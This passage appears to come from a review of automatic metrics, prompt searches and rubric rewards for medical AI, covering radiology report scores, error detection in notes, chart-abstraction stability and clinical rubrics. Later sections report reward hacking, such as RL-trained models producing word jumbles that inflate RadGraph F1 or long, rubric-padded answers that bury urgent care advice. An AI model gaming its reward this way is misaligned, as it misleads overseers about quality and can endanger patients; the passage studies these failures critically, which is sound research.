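| RadGraph F1 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GREEN | – | 0.63 |
| Number of errors that GREEN counts | – | 0.79 |
| Radiologists with each other | – | 0.81 |

The reports and the radiologists' counts are the same in both columns, so much of the change for BLEU and RadGraph F1 probably comes from different versions of the metrics. The sampling error is also large, so few of the differences between the older metrics are reliable. Yu and colleagues give BERTScore's tau a 95% interval of 0.497 to 0.503, which is implausibly narrow for 50 examinations. Ostmeier and colleagues give 0.40 to 0.56.

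GREEN's error count agrees with radiologists much better than the GREEN score does, partly because the radiologists also counted errors. The score depends on matches as well, so a long report with nine matches and three errors scores 0.75, while a short one with one match and one error scores 0.5.

It is unclear whether the GREEN score or the error count better reflects report quality. When two radiologists chose between the reports in each pair, the GREEN score agreed with their choice 62% of the time and the error count 57%. The 95% interval for the GREEN score runs from 49% to 75%, so it may have done no better than chance. The width of the interval suggests that only about half of the 100 pairs remained after the team dropped those on which the radiologists disagreed.

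GREEN was also unreliable at counting each type of error. Measured against the average radiologist's count, its count of significant errors was right for location in 60% of the reports, severity in 54%, omissions in 38% and false findings in 34%.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

The newer metric in *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives a missed emergency more weight than a missed trivial finding. It uses GPT-5.2 to extract each abnormal finding and weight it by urgency, given the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Urgent findings have a weight of 1, non-urgent findings that change treatment 0.5, minor findings 0.25 and expected findings 0. For example, calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old. The metric ignores normal findings.

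If a candidate includes a finding of weight $w$ but gets details of it wrong, it earns

$$w \cdot \frac{w}{w + E}$$

where $E$ is 0.5 for each significant mistake about the finding. The metric adds up these credits, subtracts the weights of any false findings and divides by the total weight in the reference. (A separate formula keeps negative scores above −1.) If the judge classes the large pneumothorax as urgent, the wrong side and the wrong severity each give $1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67$. The report that misses it gets 0.

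Two-thirds credit seems generous for a finding reported on the wrong side, since the error could lead a doctor to treat the wrong lung. Baharoon and colleagues assume that a radiologist will check each report, so a misplaced finding at least draws attention to the problem. The weights would be harder to defend for reports that nobody checks.

To test such cases, they wrote RadJudge, a set of 30 comparisons in which three chest radiologists agreed on the right order. Every older metric failed the three cases on location errors, while GREEN passed all three. On the three cases about clinical significance, GREEN and RadGraph F1 passed none, and CheXbert and RadCliQ passed two each. Overall, CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN passed 10, and no other metric passed more than 8.

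CRIMSON's perfect score is less impressive because RadJudge tests the same principles that the team built into the metric. For example, three of the cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan, which the other metrics don't use. On the radiologists' counts of significant errors from 2023, CRIMSON was not clearly better than GREEN. Its tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across the four groups of reports, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN. The older metrics' low score on location errors is more useful to know, because a search could exploit that weakness.

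Other recent benchmarks also tend to favour the metric that their developers introduced:

- RadPref, from the CRIMSON team, has three radiologists' ratings of 100 pairs of reports. CRIMSON's scores matched the ratings best.
- *RadMatch* (2026) tested metrics on 300 candidate reports for CT scans of the chest and abdomen. RadMatch agreed best with two radiologists' error counts. CRIMSON led narrowly, by 0.39 to 0.38, on a ranking that considered the reason for the scan.

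### Comparing reports on the same X-ray

Most of these tau values mix reports on different patients, and *RadRef* (2026) shows why that is a problem. In the 2023 data, the number of errors in a report correlates with its length at 0.546, which is higher than the correlation for any of the four original metrics in the first analysis. Longer reports have more room for errors, so a metric could get a respectable tau just by giving long reports low scores.

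A prompt search runs every prompt on the same X-rays, so it needs a metric that can correctly rank two reports on the same X-ray. RadRef compares only such pairs. *RadEval* (2025) also compared reports within each examination, using a new set of expert error counts. GREEN, BERTScore and BLEU tracked the total number of significant errors best, and GREEN was the most reliable across sections and types of error. No metric tracked insignificant errors. BLEU did well despite its low tau of 0.35, which suggests that ranking metrics on reports from different patients is a poor guide to choosing a reward.

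### Radiology metrics as rewards

Several teams have used these metrics as rewards to train the weights of report-writing models. No published study appears to have used a radiology metric as the reward in a prompt search, so the evidence for prompt search is indirect.

In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that reads chest X-rays, keeping its basic instruction fixed. They considered three rewards. The first, F1 on the labels of CheXpert (CheXbert's predecessor), varied so much between reports on the same X-ray that training collapsed early.

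RadGraph F1 was steadier but easy to exploit. In their example, the reference describes clear lungs, a normal heart and intact bones. A readable, correct report scored 0.50, while a jumble that began "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no" scored 0.75. The jumble repeated the reference's own words, while the readable report used synonyms such as "cardiac silhouette". The example doesn't show how often training would produce such text.

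The readable report scored 0.167 on BLEU-4, which counts matching phrases of up to four words, and the jumble scored 0.029, so Guo and colleagues chose BLEU-4 as the reward. Training on it raised CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506 and RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246. Training on RadGraph F1 also raised RadGraph F1, but gave worse results on the other metrics. RadGraph F1 therefore agrees fairly well with experts on ordinary reports but overrates some strange ones, a weakness Wahi warned of in LLM judges.

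Guo and colleagues also checked how often BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 gave the highest score to the same report out of four. The share rose from 61.9% before training to 78.2% after, which they took as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis had become closely linked. The share may also have risen because the four reports had become more alike, since identical reports tie on both metrics and a program may then pick the same one for both metrics by default.

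A prompt search would be less likely to produce such a jumble, because it doesn't change the task model's weights and the model already writes in sentences. But it could find an instruction to name findings in the most common wording or to repeat them in a list, and either instruction might raise RadGraph F1.

Scoring time also limits the choice of reward. GREEN takes about 1.06 seconds per report when run in batches on a high-end graphics processor, while ROUGE takes 0.015. RLPE's training scored 12,800 prompts on ten questions each, or 128,000 answers. Scoring that many radiology reports would take about 38 hours with GREEN and half an hour with ROUGE. *EditGRPO* (2025) acknowledges that GREEN agrees better with people than faster clinical metrics do, but cites its speed and cost as drawbacks for use as a reward.

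One alternative is to combine metrics that take less compute. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses four rewards. One uses CheXbert labels with extra weight for rare findings, so a model gains less by reporting only common conditions. Another averages three versions of the RadGraph score, from a simple match of terms to a full match of their links. Isolated keywords are therefore less likely to earn full marks, although they still earn some credit under the simple version.

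Another approach is to use GREEN less often. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) had a model write many reports on CT scans, scored them with GREEN, and then trained the model to write reports more like the high-scoring ones. But GREEN's developers had trained it mainly on chest X-rays. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with an average of 9.2 significant errors, its error count was off by 5.3 on average, and by 3.1 after extra training on other kinds of scan. Miscounts this large may give worse reports higher scores.

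Guo and colleagues report gains only in automatic scores, which don't show that a radiologist would find fewer mistakes. Radiologists could test this by counting errors in reports generated before and after training, without knowing which were which. The same test would also work for comparing two prompts.

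## Medical error detection and chart abstraction: searching with clinical objectives

One response to faulty scores is to put the clinical requirement into the reward itself, as two studies from early 2026 did. The first rewarded prompts for detecting medical errors in notes, and the second for giving answers that are accurate and stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Both searches improved what they targeted, but the first made models miss slightly more of the real errors, and the second usually reduced accuracy somewhat.

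### Finding planted errors

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used GEPA to find prompts that help a model decide whether a medical text contains an error. The data came from MEDEC, a public dataset in which annotators planted errors in scenarios based on medical exam questions and in real notes from hospitals in Washington state. Each text is either correct or has exactly one wrong sentence. For example, one text describes a person with an overactive enzyme and gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria instead of gout.

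GEPA used 2,189 exam-based texts to revise prompts and another 574 to choose among them. The reward was accuracy at telling correct texts from faulty ones. The model that revised the prompts was also given each planted error and its correction. The search never used the hospital notes, so results on them show whether a prompt works on a different kind of text.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The standard prompt is the one published with MEDEC, and the doctors' scores come from the dataset's creators.

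| | Exam-based texts (597) | Hospital notes (328) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 72.0 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5, GEPA prompt | 81.6 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, standard prompt | 60.2 | 53.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, GEPA prompt | 70.0 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, standard prompt | 54.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GEPA prompt | 52.1 | 50.3 | 51.5 |
| Doctor 1 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
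| Doctor 2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 71.6 |

GPT-5's gain is about 107 more correct answers out of 925, far too many to be luck. The larger models gained more on the hospital notes than on the exam-based texts, so their prompts didn't just fit the exam material. The two smallest models, with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, gained nothing overall.

GPT-5 with its new prompt beat one of the two doctors overall, but both doctors did better than it on the hospital notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, also did better on those notes, scoring 75.0% with the standard prompt. GPT-5's gain on the notes was large partly because its starting score was so low.

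For both GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, the net gain came from fewer false alarms. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-32B flagged 76.2% of the correct exam-based texts. GPT-5's best prompt contains instructions to be conservative, accept reasonable variations in practice and correct only what is clearly wrong. It also includes medical facts, such as the usual cause of infection in the heart's tricuspid valve.

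A doctor can read the prompt and spot instructions that suit the dataset better than they suit a hospital. One is "Do not invent additional errors", which follows a statement that the text has at most one error. That is true of every text in MEDEC, but a real note can have several.

### What the labels capture and what they miss

Accuracy on MEDEC is closer to the clinical goal than word overlap is for a free-text note. An annotator has decided whether each text is medically correct, and the model answers yes or no, so there is no reference wording to match. If a missing "no" makes a diagnosis wrong, the label changes, but ROUGE would hardly change. However, a model still gets full credit for detection if it flags a faulty text because of the wrong sentence.

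The planted errors also cover only some of the mistakes a clinical note can contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that MEDEC's errors all replace a right statement with a wrong one, and that the dataset has no record of the consultations. A model can therefore learn to catch medically implausible statements, but the test can't measure whether it would notice a missing allergy or a plausible symptom that the patient never mentioned. In three published audits of notes written by AI scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors.

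To test this, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed in one fact. They ran eight versions of an LLM judge and measured how often each gave the flawed note a lower score, counting ties as half. The rate was 79% to 94% when the flawed note added or altered a fact, but only 50% to 63% when it omitted one, where 50% is chance. The best judge reached 82.7% by the same measure on a sample of MEDEC, so doing well on MEDEC is little evidence that a judge can find omissions.

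Three GEPA searches did not solve the problem. In the third, one prompt's ranking score was 5.2 points higher than the original's on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 held-out consultations. The winning prompt from the first search raised false alarms on 9.1% of correct notes during development, but on 21.9% of notes in the full test.

Yet that prompt contained a good instruction, to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. During the search, the judge had to answer without reasoning first, so it could not follow this instruction. When Fox and colleagues later let it reason and reset the threshold for flagging a note, the same prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. A search can therefore undervalue a prompt because of the settings it uses to run the task model.

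### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm equally, but their consequences can be very different. Suppose 100 notes include 10 with dangerous errors. If $M$ is the number of missed errors and $F$ the number of false alarms, a search can instead minimise

$$\text{cost} = c_M M + c_F F$$

where $c_M$ and $c_F$ are the costs of one of each. The table compares two prompts, with a cost of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

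| | Missed errors | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5 | 0 | 95% | 50 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 9 | 90% | 19 |

Prompt A is more accurate, but it misses half of the dangerous errors. Prompt B scores better when mistakes are weighted by severity, for any weighting that counts a miss as worse than 2.25 false alarms.

The choice also depends on how common errors are. Prompt A misses half of them, while B misses a tenth and flags a tenth of the correct notes. If only 1 note in 100 had a dangerous error, the expected penalty per 100 notes, with the same weights, would be 5 for A and 10.9 for B, so A would be better. The penalties are equal when about 2.4% of notes contain an error.

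Qwen3-32B's accuracy and false-alarm rate with the standard prompt imply that about half or more of MEDEC's exam-based test texts contain an error. A prompt chosen by searching for the highest accuracy on these texts may strike the wrong balance between missed errors and false alarms where errors are rarer, even if both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

Fox and colleagues' results give a real example of this choice. Besides the GEPA prompt, they built a system that extracts the facts and checks them in separate steps. It caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. If a tenth of all notes had an omission, the GEPA prompt would do less harm overall whenever a miss was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. However, the multi-step system's alarms include the missing fact and its severity, which should make them quicker to check.

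In *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, Susnjak (2026) recommends building such trade-offs into the metric GEPA uses. The worked example is screening studies for a systematic review, where wrongly excluding a study may do more harm than wrongly including one. The protocol also keeps the rules for including studies outside the text GEPA is allowed to rewrite. Keeping the tax rules separate in the same way could have stopped Wahi's optimiser from deleting correct ones.

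### Who sets the weights

The search can't find the right weights for missed errors and false alarms, because those weights define what counts as a better prompt. A missed error mostly harms the patient, while false alarms waste clinicians' time and may lead them to start ignoring the alarms. A developer who scores prompts by plain accuracy is in effect treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

A practical approach is to give clinicians the break-even point. They then only have to agree that a missed error is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, not that it is exactly ten times as bad. A single weight for all errors may be too crude, since clinicians may judge a missing penicillin allergy differently from a misspelt drug name that any pharmacist would recognise.

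The same question arises with expert-written scoring schemes. OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark has 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written by physicians. *GAPS* (2025) criticises it because people chose the weights without a transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another, and proposes deriving criteria from medical guidelines. That makes the reasons easier to check, but a treatment guideline may not specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed error.

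### Prompts that survive rewording

Chart abstraction turns free text in medical records into structured data, such as the type of multiple sclerosis a patient has. Hospitals and software vendors often reword the prompts for this work, and a seemingly harmless change may alter the answers. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues therefore searched for prompts that were both accurate and stable.

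They measured stability with the flip rate, the share of paraphrases that change the model's answer. If a record gets the answer $a_0$ with the original prompt and the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ with $K$ paraphrases of it, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of answers among } a_1, \dots, a_K \text{ that differ from } a_0}{K}$$

A record whose answer changes on one of three paraphrases has a flip rate of one third. The prompt's flip rate is the average over all records.

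The search maximised

$$J(P) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\,F(P) + \lambda_{\text{stab}}\,S(P)$$

where $F$ is the accuracy of prompt $P$ and $S$ is its flip rate with a minus sign. In each round, a language model saw wrong answers and unstable ones and proposed new prompts. The search adopted the best proposal only if it raised $J$. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared a search for accuracy alone with one that gave both terms a weight of 0.5.

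Two of the three tasks came from MedAlign, a set of requests that clinicians wrote about patient records. In one, the model had to decide whether a record contained the information needed to answer a request. In the other, it had to decide whether another model's answer was correct. The third task was to find the type of multiple sclerosis in a neurology note. The table gives accuracy and flip rate in percent, averaged over three runs.

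| Task and model | Accuracy-only search: accuracy | Accuracy-only search: flip rate | Joint search: accuracy | Joint search: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the record answer it? Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7 | 7.8 | 78.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3 | 30.9 | 52.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3 | 24.9 | 64.7 | 24.2 |
| Is the answer correct? Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0 | 8.9 | 65.3 | 1.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7 | 22.9 | 57.3 | 16.9 |
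| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 26.2 |
| Multiple sclerosis type. Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 7.3 | 84.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7 | 22.0 | 68.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3 | 17.1 | 88.0 | 15.6 |

The joint search had a lower flip rate in eight of the nine cases and lower accuracy in seven. On average, the flip rate was 7.4 points lower and accuracy 3.7 points lower. Each search used only 50 records, so a single record changes accuracy by two points, and several of the differences are too small to mean much. The search also appears to have chosen its prompts on the same 50 records that produced these scores, which would make the scores look better than they would on new records.

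Llama-4 Maverick's first result shows a weakness in the objective. Its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy also fell, to 52.7% on a question with two possible answers. A prompt that made the model always answer "yes" would have a flip rate of zero. If half of the right answers were "yes", that prompt would score $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, higher than both the accuracy-only result (0.16) and the joint one (just under 0.25). Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't report how often the model gave each answer, so it isn't clear whether the joint prompt made it favor one. A minimum accuracy requirement would make such prompts less likely to win.

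A model can also give the same wrong answer under every wording, so a low flip rate doesn't make an answer right. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) describes a related search on hospital discharge summaries, in which an automatic procedure revised one of three prompt variants to reduce its disagreements with the other two. A targeted group of disagreements fell from 547 to 75. The procedure checked that the output still had the required fields and permitted values, but the newly agreed answers could pass those checks and still be wrong.

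Stability is still worth measuring separately, because prompts with similar accuracy often had very different flip rates. Century Health, the company behind the experiment by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, now checks flip rates before it releases a new prompt. But the link between flip rates and patient safety is untested. The flip rate also weights all changes equally, so a switch between two types of multiple sclerosis counts as much as one between "unknown" and "not documented".

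### Using clinicians' work as the target

When the output is longer than a label, clinicians can still define a good answer through examples or a rubric. *Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 145 templates that Stanford specialists had written to tell other doctors what to include when asking for advice. It ran a prompt search on 20 of them and tested the results on the other 125. An LLM judge compared each generated template with the specialists' version, and the search penalised missing items and excessive length.

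OpenAI's o3 covered 92.2% of the specialists' items, but its templates were 2.58 times as long as theirs. When a language model cut them to the specialists' length by keeping the items it ranked as most important, coverage fell to 60.4%. The length penalty had evidently not led o3 to select the most important items. Errors by the judge were not the main cause of the drop, because three physicians fully agreed with 94.1% of its matches. McCoy and colleagues don't give scores from before the search, so the gain from prompt optimisation is unknown.

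In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 consultations. A rubric counted as valid only if an LLM judge using it always scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite. Each accepted rubric took about 18 minutes to write and cost $29.50, while a language model could write one for $0.02.

Two clinicians' rubrics for the same consultation agreed only moderately when used to rank ten notes, with a median Kendall's tau between 0.38 and 0.57 across seven versions of the note-writing system. Changes to the system's prompts and structure left its median score at about 84%, while newer language models raised it to about 95%. These results suggest that a better model can matter more than better wording, though the study didn't test automated prompt search and was run by the company that makes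 the system.

*ClinAlign* (2026) trained a model's weights instead of searching for a prompt. Automatically drafted rubrics raised the model's HealthBench score by 16.0 points, and having physicians revise the rubrics increased the gain modestly, to 17.7 points.

A rubric also needs a judge to apply it. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) had three leading models score the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases with the same rubric. The models gave average scores of 57%, 59% and 74%, so the reward in a prompt search could depend heavily on which judge a team picked. Buckley and colleagues then used GEPA to try to bring Qwen3-32B's scores closer to physicians' scores. The results were inconsistent, and on one task agreement fell from 72% to 63%. Training the model's weights on 2 to 46 cases per task improved agreement on all five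 tasks, by 4 to 15 points.

### When a higher rubric score means a worse answer

Rubrics can be exploited too. The clearest medical evidence comes from training model weights, but a prompt search with the same reward would favour similar answers if it could find instructions that produce them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on automatically written medical rubrics. Three strong LLM judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

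A better judge helped, but it couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. In the study by Shah and colleagues, every criterion describes something to reward. One must discourage repetition, but nothing automatically deducts points for an invented symptom.

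In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that reflects physicians' consensus fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper found that adding up points caused part of the drop. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

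Adding up rubric scores can reward an answer that leaves out the most urgent advice. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria: calling an ambulance, waiting for it safely, rest, fluids and follow-up. An answer that omits the ambulance but meets the other four criteria scores 80%, while a short answer that covers only the emergency scores 40%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. The answer without the ambulance would lose both emergency points and score 60%, which is still more than the short answer. The short answer would win only if the emergency group outweighed the other three criteria combined, so grouping still requires choosing weights.

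The full method also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. Using it in training raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the score for individual conversations from 32.1 to 35.0. The consensus score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. An LLM judge produced all these scores, and clinicians haven't confirmed the size of the drop or the partial recovery.

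Averages can also hide harm to particular cases. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers discarded one round of training. The round had raised the model's average score on the professional part of HealthBench from 0.503 to 0.601 but lowered its score on a subset of the conversations by 0.252. A search that kept whatever had the highest average would have accepted that round.
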